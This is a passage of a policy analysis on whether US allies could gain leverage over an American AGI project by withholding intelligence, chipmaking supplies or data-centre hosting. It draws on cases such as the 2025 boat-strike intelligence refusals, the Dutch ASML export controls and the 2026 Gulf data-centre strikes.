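Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, publicly ordered his security forces on the day of the CNN report to stop communicating with American agencies until the strikes ended, according to Defense News' *Colombia to suspend intelligence sharing with US over boat strikes* (2025). His order did not make clear what information Colombia would withhold, and within days his ministers said that cooperation against drug trafficking would continue. Washington had already imposed financial sanctions on Petro and his family in October.

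The Dutch refusal had a different cause and may have been wider. In October the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services said publicly that they had become more selective about what they shared with the Americans. Himes and Castro (2025), two Democrats on the House intelligence committee, cited this in a letter to the director of national intelligence and said the restrictions included intelligence on Russia. They quoted the military service's head as saying, "Sometimes we don't share things anymore." His civilian counterpart said they were watching for politicised intelligence and human rights violations. Neither man identified a specific report his service had withheld, so outsiders cannot judge how much intelligence the Americans lost.

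The reporting on Britain is also uncertain, because it relies on anonymous sources and the British government would not comment. The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the CNN report "false" but did not explain why, according to Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* (2025). In September 2026 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, still said only that Britain and Canada had "reportedly" halted this sharing.

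### Whether the strikes changed

The strikes continued after Bertrand's report, by which time they had killed 76 people. By September 2026 they had killed at least 231 people in 69 strikes, according to CBS News' *4 killed in U.S. strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean* (2026). In August the administration said it wanted to extend the campaign to land, as ABC News reported in *After killing hundreds in boat strikes, US military expands campaign on land* (2026). Another strike killed six people on 30 November, according to Ceder's *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (2026).

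In the autumn of 2025 the strikes shifted towards the eastern Pacific, where British intelligence from the Caribbean would have been less useful. Losing that intelligence might have contributed to the shift, but nobody has reported that it did. The United States could evidently find boats well enough with its own aircraft, ships and satellites.

Britain may not have expected withholding intelligence to stop the strikes. Under international law, a state shares responsibility for another's unlawful act if it knowingly helps to commit it. The lawyers writing for Just Security argued that after 20 announced strikes no government could plead ignorance of how the Americans might use its information. Withholding it protected British ministers and officials whether or not the strikes continued, much as closing French airspace kept France out of the Libya raid. But the separation was incomplete, because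 British personnel served on American warships in the Caribbean during the strikes, according to defence ministry records reported by Overton (2026) in *UK military personnel served on US warships during Caribbean strikes*.

Mexico also opposed the strikes but offered the United States an alternative. In November 2025 it announced an arrangement under which its own navy would intercept suspected boats near its coast, so that the Americans would have no reason to bomb them. This did not end the campaign, but it was aimed more directly at American conduct than the British refusal was, because it gave the Americans a way to pursue their stated goal of reducing drug shipments by sea without killing anyone.

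### How intelligence differs from territory

An ally can withhold intelligence without telling anyone, whereas it usually has to admit closing an air base because aircraft stop landing there. An agency can delay a report, leave out a detail or send nothing on one subject while continuing to share everything else. This secrecy protects the ally from reprisal, since Washington may never be sure that anything is missing. It also makes the refusal weak as leverage, because the ally cannot bargain over something it denies withholding, and the Americans cannot make a concession to end a refusal they have not noticed.

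Partial withholding also makes old cases hard to interpret. Just Security lists France among the countries that curtailed intelligence cooperation over the 2003 invasion of Iraq. FIIA's *Transatlantic intelligence ties remain strong*, a commentary from a Finnish research institute, uses the same dispute to show that cooperation continued, because France kept providing critical intelligence against terrorism. The two accounts could both be accurate, since the French and American services had good reason to keep working together on terrorism despite the disagreement over Iraq.

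Allies also exchange intelligence with the United States, and often one side provides it in return for the use of territory. Under a 1962 agreement described in The Intercept's *Snowden Archive*, the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, gave the Turkish general staff intelligence, equipment and training in return for listening sites in Turkey. The United States supplies most of its allies with far more intelligence than they could collect alone, but it depends on them for some knowledge and contacts. The Atlantic Council's *By alienating its intelligence partners, the US risks losing more than trust* (2026) mentions diplomatic experience in Iran and relationships with the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. An ally that can offer such help has leverage on that subject, but by withholding it, the ally risks losing American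 intelligence on many others.

The larger supplier of intelligence can apply forceful pressure by withholding it. On 5 March 2025 the United States announced that it had paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine, then at war with Russia, to press President Volodymyr Zelenskyy to negotiate. Just Security noted that officials were already suggesting the pause would be temporary if Ukraine took certain steps. About a week later Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States resumed sharing intelligence. According to an analysis from Carleton University in Canada, losing the intelligence hurt Ukraine far more than losing weapons deliveries, because Ukraine used it to offset Russia's larger numbers.

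Ukraine also supplied intelligence to the United States. In an interview with Harvard's Belfer Center, the intelligence historian Calder Walton pointed out that this reportedly included very valuable information, particularly about Russia. But Ukraine did not have time to use it as leverage. If it had withheld its reports, American analysts would have known less about the Russian army, while Ukrainian soldiers were already dying for lack of warnings and targets. The United States could wait longer, and it prevailed within days.

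The intelligence pause does not fully explain why Zelenskyy accepted a ceasefire proposal. He had other reasons, including the simultaneous suspension of American arms. Still, the pause came closer to changing another government's policy than anything Britain or the Netherlands did that year. In *Intelligence sharing and NATO*, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, called the pause a "flashing amber light" for America's other partners.

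### What allies did in 2026

Allies spent much of 2026 trying to depend less on American intelligence. Sweden's parliament approved the changes needed for a new civilian foreign intelligence agency, and Japan began to set up its first centralised intelligence body since the Second World War. Gulf states were reportedly sharing more with one another after Washington failed to warn them that the Iran war was about to start. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) describes these changes and says that working-level cooperation within Five Eyes appeared to be continuing.

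Europe also still needed American intelligence. The Contrarian's *Transatlantic Intelligence Sharing Is Under Pressure* (2026) reports that in July the CIA was warning European governments that Russia might attempt limited attacks on NATO members. In it, Tapio Vaskio, an adviser to defence companies, argues that Europe should build up its own collection and share more among neighbours without breaking with Washington. That would make a European refusal easier to sustain, because Europe would lose less if the United States retaliated. But new agencies take years to recruit sources and build equipment, so European governments could not count on having that capacity in a dispute over AGI in the next year or two.

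### An ally that needs American information

An ally trying to oversee an American AGI project would be in a worse position than Turkey in 1975. The United States needed Turkey's sites to collect data on Soviet missiles, but with AGI the ally would be the one needing information. It would want to know what the newest model could do, whether its developers could control it, and what the American government intended to use it for. An American company or the government itself would hold most of that information.

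The United States can also withhold all intelligence on a subject from its partners. On 20 July 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, reportedly barred US agencies from giving foreign governments any intelligence on the peace talks between Russia and Ukraine. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025), citing CBS News, reports that the order applied even to the other Five Eyes members. Those countries had shared intelligence with the United States since the 1940s, and some of them were arming Ukraine. An AGI project that the government considered decisive for national security would be an obvious subject for a similar order.

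Suppose Britain withheld its own intelligence to learn more about the project. It could hold back, for example, reports on Chinese AI laboratories or on foreign spies trying to steal American models, but this would damage its own interests, because Britain would not want China to win the race or steal the models either. The United States could respond by cutting the little it had been telling Britain about AGI. Britain would then know less about the project than before it refused, and would have to decide whether to give in without knowing how far the work had advanced.

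New Zealand's law suggests a partial way round this. It did not require the United States to disclose anything, but left the decision on ship visits to a New Zealand official, who could refuse if unsatisfied. An ally could apply the same rule to AI systems that Americans wanted to run or sell on its territory. AI models would be harder to judge than ships, because a naval expert can tell a good deal about a ship's weapons from its type, but nobody can assess an unreleased model from outside a data centre. The ally would need to test the model or see reliable results from someone who had. Like New Zealand's ban, the rule would cover only what entered the country.

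Foreign researchers can get some independent information by testing released models, without asking the American government. But they can lose access to those models. In 2026 the Trump administration cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two leading models made by the American company Anthropic, and then reversed the decision, according to The Contrarian. Researchers also learn nothing from these tests about the stronger models that a company keeps for its own use, which would matter most in an AGI project.

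An ally would therefore have to secure its sources of information before it refused anything. It might place its own staff inside the project, for example, or agree on regular reports while relations were good. Washington could still expel the staff and stop the reports, but the ally would at least know that something had changed.

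## Chips and the machines that make them

Allies have few ways to find out what happens inside an American AGI project, but they supply much of the hardware it would run on. So far Washington has used this trade as leverage more than its allies have, mainly to stop them from selling to China.

### What the allies supply

A chip factory prints circuits onto a silicon wafer one layer at a time. The finest layers need machines that print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML can build these machines, and it makes about 70 a year. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, an essay by Dylan that draws on interviews with former American and Dutch officials, explains why nobody has copied them. To produce the light, a laser hits tiny droplets of tin tens of thousands of times a second and heats them to about 220,000 degrees Celsius. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works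 in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors that only the German company Zeiss can make. Developing this technology cost tens of billions of dollars. Canon, a Japanese company, has long worked on a method that stamps the pattern onto the wafer instead, but it has not found a way to stop the stamps wearing out.

ASML also dominates the previous generation of machines, which use deep ultraviolet light (DUV) and can make chips somewhat behind the leading edge. Its only competitor there is Nikon, another Japanese company.

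Taiwan's TSMC is the world's largest contract chipmaker, according to the British think tank Chatham House. It makes Nvidia's AI processors and the TPUs that Google designs with the American company Broadcom. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Together they could do as much computing as 2 million H100s, Nvidia's 2022 chip, which researchers use as a unit of computing power.

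AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, lead this market, and the American company Micron is the only other large producer. Japanese companies make much of the world's supply of wafers and most of its photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the printed pattern.

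The United States could often replace one host of its forces with another, but chip suppliers handle successive stages of one process, so a single refusal could in principle stop the production of leading AI chips. A factory that lacks photoresist, for example, cannot make up for it with extra memory. For this reason, Chatham House describes ASML as a bargaining chip for the Netherlands, and Rishi Sunak, a former British prime minister, has recommended an "ASML strategy" of occupying chokepoints.

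But most of these suppliers could not easily aim a refusal at the United States alone. American AI companies rely on ASML's machines only indirectly, through the chips they buy from TSMC. If the Dutch government stopped deliveries only to factories on American soil, TSMC could keep making Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. To cut off Nvidia, the Dutch would have to cut off TSMC, which would hurt Taiwan and every other country that buys TSMC's chips. Taiwan could target the United States directly by refusing to ship finished chips to American buyers, but it depends on the United States for weapons, and perhaps for rescue if China invades.

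### What American companies hold in return

ASML's monopoly is partly American in origin. In 1996 Congress cut the Department of Energy's funding for EUV research, and Intel set up a consortium to continue the work. ASML joined in 1999, while tensions with Japan kept Nikon and Canon out. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, along with its licence to the technology.

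According to Dylan, ASML still builds its EUV machines under a licence from the Department of Energy. Its subsidiary Cymer, in San Diego, makes the light source, which has more than 450,000 parts. Another subsidiary, in San José, develops the instruments that find defects on finished wafers. ASML's largest research site outside Europe is in Connecticut. The machines also contain chips that American companies designed with American software.

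The other allies depend on American suppliers too. Chip factories in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan use American machines to deposit and etch the layers between rounds of printing. Their engineers use American design software, and their most valuable customers for AI chips are American. Japan has chosen a project called Noetra to build its own AI models for robots and factories, but Noetra plans to train them on about 27,500 Nvidia processors, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

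Brookings lists several ways Washington might punish allies merely for cooperating more closely on AI, such as attaching conditions to sales of advanced chips, tightening the terms on which foreigners use American cloud services, imposing tariffs on semiconductors, or bringing up military protection. The report opposes using allied supplies "as instruments of pressure", because that would invite the confrontation allies should be trying to avoid. It would prefer both sides to treat their mutual dependence as a reason for restraint. The report expects an American reaction even though it is discussing commercial independence, a more modest aim than oversight of an AGI project.

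### How the Dutch came to restrict their own exports

The longest test of ASML's value as leverage began in October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of 11 types of chipmaking equipment to China. It then asked its allies to do the same. The Netherlands had withheld EUV machines from China since 2019, but ASML was still selling DUV machines there. President Joe Biden raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, in January 2023, and the two governments reached an unpublished deal later that month.

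Japan introduced controls on 23 types of equipment in July 2023. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay strongly opposed to the American policy, argues that Washington dragged both countries into its contest with China against their will.

The Dutch rules, announced in June 2023, covered the most precise DUV machines, those that can line up one layer of circuits over another to within 1.5 nanometres. ASML could keep shipping them under licence until January 2024, and its Chinese customers hurried to buy. It reportedly sent 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and another 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 to 29 per cent in a year. American officials complained, and the Dutch government revoked some of the licences.

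The United States had meanwhile extended its own export controls to Dutch machines. Normally, these controls apply to a foreign product only if American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually a quarter. In October 2023 the United States lowered that share to zero for DUV machines accurate to between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres and bound for advanced Chinese factories, so a machine with any American part needed an American licence. In September 2024 the Netherlands adopted the same limits, which ended the American rule's application and returned the licensing decisions to the Dutch government.

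The foreign direct product rule lets the US Department of Commerce control goods made abroad with American technology or software, even if they contain no American parts. Advanced chip factories all use some American technology, so the rule can cover almost anything they make. In December 2024 the United States used it to control the re-export of ASML machines from third countries.

The rule lets Washington stop a Dutch company from selling to China, but not make it sell to Americans. If the Netherlands withheld machines from the United States, Washington would have to retaliate in another way, most obviously by blocking exports of Cymer's light sources. ASML could then not build EUV machines for anyone, including the factories that supply Nvidia. Dylan calls this "mutually assured destruction at best" for the Dutch, since Washington could extend the dispute to finance or defence.

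### Whether the Dutch had any leverage

There is some evidence that allies won concessions from the United States over chip controls. In October 2022 the United States imposed export controls that hurt its own companies, before it asked the Dutch to restrict theirs. Alan Estevez, the official in charge of export controls, said that allies had wanted to see America put "skin in the game", and called the October controls a down payment. The Dutch also got a long delay between the deal and the end of shipments.

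Dylan thinks these concessions were smaller than they look. Washington would not have adopted the October controls unless it expected them to hurt Chinese chipmaking, and the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance. The former American officials Dylan interviewed said they could have imposed the foreign direct product rule from the beginning. One called the rule a "pistol on the table". Some had feared that foreign companies would redesign their products to avoid American parts, but they waited mainly because Biden wanted to repair America's alliances. None mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

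These former officials were speaking in hindsight and had an interest in appearing to have been in control. The Dutch also never threatened to withhold machines from American customers, so the case does not prove that such a threat would have failed. It is still discouraging, because the Netherlands had a lot to lose by giving way. The dispute was over immersion DUV machines, and China bought 70 per cent of those that ASML sold in 2024. A government that would not use ASML to protect ASML's own sales seems unlikely to use it to gain a say over American AI companies, unless it comes to see AGI as a much greater danger to the Netherlands than lost exports.

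The Dutch were also relying on American goodwill, which can disappear after an election. Biden's officials held back because they valued the alliance, and several told Dylan they regretted not acting sooner.

### The MATCH Act

In late 2026 Congress was considering the MATCH Act, which would give allies with large chip-equipment industries, including the Netherlands and Japan, 150 days to adopt controls on China comparable to America's. If an ally did not, the bill would require the Commerce Department to extend American controls to that ally's equipment, according to *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026), a report by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The controls would cover servicing as well as sales. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion in sales to China was at risk.

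The Dutch response was unusually blunt. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands would not simply be told what to do. If the bill passed, he would ask Washington not to enforce it (Stan 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). He was also working with Germany, France and the European Commission, and would consider countermeasures with the EU (Ma 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, a Chinese state newspaper article relaying Reuters). On 2 December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise". President Emmanuel Macron of France, standing beside him, said Europe must show solidarity with a member state under economic pressure (Reuters 2026, *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China*).

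By then the sponsors had attached the bill to the annual defence budget, and Congress was due to vote in the middle of the month. Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026) described the bill as almost certain to pass as long as it stayed attached.

The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) confirms that the EU was preparing for a trade confrontation. But there is no public sign that Dutch ministers proposed withholding machines from American factories. They were trying to keep the right to sell to China, and a dispute over deliveries to the United States would have put ASML's other large markets at risk too.

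### Greenland and the missing threat

Europe had an even stronger motive for such a threat in January 2026, when President Trump was using tariffs to press his demand for Greenland, a self-governing part of Denmark. European governments considered using the Anti-Coercion Instrument for the first time, Hajdari (2026) reported for Euronews. This 2023 law lets the EU answer economic pressure on one member with joint measures, including export limits that could legally cover ASML's machines. Trump retreated in a speech at Davos before the EU had used the law.

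Chatham House's *Trump's Davos speech backed off escalation in Greenland* (2026) concluded that the instrument could be a powerful weapon. Even if the prospect of retaliation influenced Trump, that is not evidence that chips provide leverage. Hajdari's report instead emphasised the strength of Europe's single market of 450 million consumers, which American companies want to sell to.

Since 2025, no allied government is known to have threatened to withhold chips or chipmaking equipment from the United States, over Greenland or anything else. An ally might have done so in private, but Washington would have had little reason to keep the threat secret.

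China has been less restrained, and by May 2025 it had answered American controls and tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that carmakers and arms manufacturers need for magnets. That November, under a truce between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States suspended for a year a rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended its newest controls on rare earths. Withholding an essential input can therefore change American policy, including on technology. But China did not rely on American troops for its defence, and it had a very large economy to absorb reprisals.

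### Why a chip cut-off works slowly

When Saudi Arabia closed its airspace in May 2026, the aircraft protecting ships in the Strait of Hormuz immediately lost airspace they needed. A chip cut-off, by contrast, has almost no effect on the first day, because every chip already in a data centre keeps working. The loss grows over time as new chips fail to arrive.

Simple arithmetic shows how fast. Suppose the stock of AI chips would have doubled every T months. After m months it would have been 2^(m/T) times as large. If all deliveries stop, it stays where it was, so it falls short of the trend by this fraction:

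1 − 2^(−m/T)

Growth in the world's stock of AI computing capacity seems to be slowing a little. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated in its *Data Insights* that the stock was doubling every seven months. It has also estimated that the stock tripled during 2025, which implies a doubling every 7.6 months. In October 2026, it found that the capacity added each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year, or doubling every nine months.

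The October figure measures new chips, not the whole stock, but it can be converted into a growth rate for the stock. The stock tripled in 2025, so if it started the year at one unit, two units were added. If additions then grow 2.5-fold a year, five units are added in 2026 and 12.5 in 2027, bringing the stock to 8 and then 20.5. That means the stock doubles about every 8.5 months in 2026 and every 8.8 months in 2027, so nine months is a reasonable round figure for a cut-off that began at the end of 2026.

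| Length of total cut-off | Shortfall if T is 9 months | Shortfall if T is 7.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 21% | 24% |
| 6 months | 37% | 42% |
| 9 months | 50% | 56% |
| 12 months | 60% | 67% |

A partial cut-off would cause a proportionally smaller shortfall. If allies stopped half of the new chips for six months, the shortfall would be about 18 per cent, half of the 37 per cent caused by a full cut-off.

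The shortfall also shrinks once deliveries resume. If a three-month cut-off occurred with T at nine months and factories never made up the lost production, the stock would be only 10 per cent below trend a year after the cut-off began, because the total would have grown much larger than the number of missing chips. If the factories had kept running and stored the chips, they could deliver them all when the dispute ended, and the shortfall would nearly vanish.

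These percentages describe the total stock, but a government determined to build AGI could protect its own project. Epoch AI found that the leading laboratories do not use most of the world's AI compute. During a cut-off, Washington could move chips to the project from cloud companies, advertisers and ordinary users, and the project might even keep growing. That would be expensive and unpopular, and would probably require commandeering private property. Without such a transfer, the laboratories would lose more of their expected compute than the table suggests, because they have been growing faster than the industry. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate it doubles every six months (T is six months), so a six-month cut-off would leave OpenAI with half the compute it had expected.

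### What would change the delay

The delay also depends on which ally refuses. The timings below are rough inferences from how factories work, and they apply if the refusal affects TSMC's production for American customers.

| Refusal | When it would start to reduce new AI chips |
|---|---|
| Taiwan stops shipping finished processors | Within weeks |
| South Korea stops shipping memory | When the companies that assemble AI processors run out of stock |
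| Japan stops shipping photoresist | When factories run out, plus the roughly three months it takes to process a wafer |
| The Netherlands stops servicing machines | Gradually, as machines break down |
| The Netherlands stops shipping new machines | After a year or more, because existing machines keep working |

Refusing to sell machines is ASML's best-known power, but it would therefore take the longest to have an effect. Withholding servicing would have an effect sooner. ASML stations engineers alongside its machines, and some repairs, such as replacing the wiring around the nozzle of the EUV light source, require skills learned only by experience. The MATCH Act would restrict servicing in China for much the same reason, since a ban on new sales does not affect machines that Chinese factories already own.

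Stockpiles would delay the effect of any refusal. AI chips are small for their value and easy to ship by air, so American companies could buy ahead if they expected trouble. Brookings advises middle powers to build such reserves in case the United States cuts them off, and Washington could do the same in case they cut it off. A long public argument before a refusal would give it time to prepare, as Turkey's long negotiations did before the Iraq war.

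Factories in the United States would also help. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC showed the first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell processors made at TSMC's Arizona plant. At the time, such chips still had to go to Taiwan for the final step of joining processor and memory. More American production would weaken a Taiwanese refusal, but not a Dutch or Japanese one, because the Arizona plant uses the same machines and chemicals as TSMC's plants in Taiwan.

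Over several years the United States would look for replacements for the materials too. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, recounts that South Korea built up its own producers after Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to it in 2019. An EUV machine would take far longer to replace than a chemical, but the United States would start with Cymer and the original American research, which no other country trying to copy ASML has had.

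### Progress without new chips

A project that received no new chips could still improve its models by finding better ways to train them. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each.

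That is a small amount of work for the chips already installed. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically achieve perhaps 40 per cent of that during training. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would take about a month to perform 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, first published in January 2026, counted more than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide. With the growth estimated above, there would be about 40 million by the end of the year, and the training run would use a quarter of one per cent of them. A cut-off would therefore not stop developers training a new model, although they need many more chips for experiments and for serving customers.

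*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer needs a sixth of the computing to reach the same result a year later. If the project's stock of chips also grows 2.5-fold a year, its effective computing grows 15-fold. With no new chips for a year, its effective computing would still grow sixfold, a level it would otherwise have reached in about eight months. A year-long cut-off would therefore set the project back only about four months, and a three-month cut-off about one.

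That estimate is probably too low, because researchers test new methods by running experiments on chips. The sixfold gains came in years when laboratories had more chips to experiment with every quarter. Kaplan himself called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If algorithmic progress stopped completely without new chips, a one-year cut-off would cause a full year's delay. The delay would probably be between four and twelve months, but nobody has run an experiment that would narrow that range.

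The allies also would not know whether their refusal was holding the project back or had merely pushed its researchers to use their existing chips better. They could count the chips they had withheld, but algorithmic improvements happen inside the laboratories, where outsiders could not see them.

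## Data centres on allied soil

Cutting off the supply of new chips takes months to hurt, because the chips already installed keep working. A government with an American company's data centre on its soil could do harm sooner by switching off the centre's electricity. But that would stop only chips in its own country, and most of the chips American AI companies use are in the United States.

### Where the computing is

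Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, which leaves 18 per cent elsewhere. There seems to be no published figure for the share of the leading American AI companies' computing that is abroad, but these estimates imply a rough ceiling of a fifth (18 parts in 90), which assumes that American companies use every AI chip outside China. The real share is probably well below that, because European, Gulf and Asian companies use some of those chips.

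An individual laboratory could still be above average. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can use many AI supercomputers remotely.

America's traditional allies host very little AI computing power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, puts the European Union's share of the most powerful AI computing below 5 per cent. All of Europe's large, publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one cluster in Indiana that Amazon runs for Anthropic. South Korea, whose companies dominate the supply of AI memory, had no large AI cluster publicly known to be operating.

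The largest foreign projects are in the Gulf. In May 2025 President Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates unveiled a planned campus in Abu Dhabi that would draw five gigawatts, as much as five typical nuclear power plants produce. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt site for OpenAI that will cost $30 billion. The first 200 megawatts were due to start in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, had passed 200 megawatts by December 2025. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reported in September that the state-backed company Humain was planning more than six gigawatts in Saudi Arabia.

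The Abu Dhabi campus is mainly for serving users. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as a platform for fast services to people within 2,000 miles, nearly half the world's population. The campus could also train models. The Abilene data centre had about 100,000 chips when it reached 200 megawatts. The same number of chips in Abu Dhabi could perform 10^26 operations in under a month, and by Jared Kaplan's account Anthropic used fewer operations than that to train most of its 2026 models.

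American policy may keep the most advanced AI training out of the Gulf anyway. In *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan (2025) advised Washington to keep it in the United States and its closest allies, and suggested Britain and Australia as trusted partners. That would give both governments more to withhold, but it would take time. Carnegie estimates that a large British data centre takes about 34 months to go from approval to operation.

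### Who controls a site

Several parties each control part of a foreign data centre. These are the main ones at Stargate UAE.

| Role | Who fills it | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | G42, an Emirati AI company | The site and buildings |
| Operators | G42 with Oracle and other American companies | The machines and the software on them |
| Main user | OpenAI | Its models, and what work it sends there |
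| Chip licensor | The US government | Deliveries of new chips |
| Host government | The Emirati authorities | Permits, taxes and police |
| Power supplier | State-owned utilities | Electricity |

The Emirati government could act against the site with unusual ease. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, and officials can give orders to the utilities. In most allied democracies, a government would have to deal with private owners and power companies, and would need legal grounds that could hold up in court.

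Washington's main hold over the campus is the supply of chips. The 2025 agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres. The campus's computing capacity is reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, so the Emirati government cannot take it over for its own use without breaking the agreement.

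### What a host could do, and how the company could respond

Before construction, a host can refuse or delay permits. In a financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, each year of delay costs a typical 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5 per cent of its lifetime value. But a company that has not yet built can go to another country, and most companies choose sites mainly by how soon they can get power. A government known for holding up permits would attract few data centres.

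Once a site is running, the host can require local partners, keep certain data in the country, tax the operator and demand inspections. The Carnegie study predicts that hosts will also gain a substantial say over which safety evaluations AI models must pass. That is plausible for models running on their soil, and it is the closest that hosting comes to oversight. But a company that disliked the tests could run its newest model only in America, just as the US Navy could keep its destroyers out of New Zealand's ports.

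The host country could do the most immediate damage by cutting the power. The study estimates that 100 megawatts of recent Nvidia chips earn nearly $200 million a month, so cutting off a gigawatt would lose about $2 billion a month. Backup generators could keep a site going for a while. Some data centres have their own gas turbines, and there the host would also have to stop the gas or order the operator to shut down.

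The most drastic step is to seize the equipment. International law generally lets a state take foreign property for a public purpose if it pays compensation, and a company that thought the payment too low could spend years in arbitration. The host would gain valuable equipment, which accounts for about 80 per cent of the cost of building a data centre. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) found that chip production had become a binding limit on how fast companies could expand. But operators replace this equipment every three to six years, and the host would need American permission to buy more.

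A host that seized the machines would not necessarily get the AI models on them. If the developer could still reach the machines, it could erase the model files or destroy the keys needed to decrypt them, since it can keep copies in other countries. It could also set this up in advance, in case the host cut the connection first. The host could then run a freely available model on the seized chips, perhaps a Chinese one, but it would have lost the American model.

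Washington can also cut off a service by restricting who may use it. When it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order, according to Brookings. Working chips in an Emirati data centre would not have given anyone access to those models during the suspension.

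### The drone strikes of March 2026

The Iran war tested how quickly companies can move computing work out of a country. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE, and another drone exploded near a third centre, in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of AWS's size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military.

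Cloud companies divide each region into separate zones so that customers can carry on if one fails. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE at once. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that the usual safeguards failed because they did not allow for damage at several sites at the same time. 404 Media reported that AWS first expected to restore connections within hours, then said it would need at least a day. AWS advised customers to recover their systems elsewhere, ideally in Europe.

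Careem, a Dubai company, moved its services to other AWS regions overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*. The data centres were much slower to recover. In mid-September AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the Emirati zones, and its Bahrain region was still effectively offline. AWS said most customers had nevertheless re-established their operations in other regions (quoted in Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

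Companies should find it easier to cope with a government closing a data centre than with a drone strike, because the government would probably give more warning and would not have to destroy any data. But the sites Iran hit were not AI data centres, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), so the Gulf evidence doesn't show how well AI services would cope. Ordinary cloud services can move to almost any server with spare capacity, whereas a leading AI model needs many scarce chips. OpenAI could quickly copy a model from Abu Dhabi to Texas, but if every chip in Texas was busy, it would have to drop other work to run the model.

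The local population suffered more from the strikes than the United States did. AWS's own publications suggest that Bahrain had moved about 85 per cent of its government data to the company's Bahrain region by 2026. An American contractor told DefenseScoop that AWS keeps classified and sensitive US government work in the United States.

### How a data centre differs from a base

Distance matters far less to computing than to aircraft. If Abu Dhabi closed a data centre, users' answers would come from further away and arrive a fraction of a second later. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say this delay is not significant for most uses of AI today. It may become significant for self-driving cars and industrial robots, and some countries' privacy laws already require certain data to stay within their borders. But the computing that has to stay near users mostly serves the host country's own people,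 so a government that shut it down would hurt them first.

Computing work can also leave a country faster than an army can. Careem moved its computing work in one night, whereas the 4th Infantry Division needed weeks to redirect its equipment from Turkey to Kuwait in 2003. Chips take longer to move than computing work, because someone has to remove them and find another building with enough power and cooling, and the host country might not let them leave.

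Money already spent on a data centre or a base gives the host country some leverage. A company with billions of dollars in one place will accept conditions that it would have rejected before building. The leverage is greater with data centres than with bases, because a company has to make a profit, whereas the Pentagon can abandon a runway if a war requires it. But it fades as the chips age, because after a few years the company can put the next generation of chips somewhere else.

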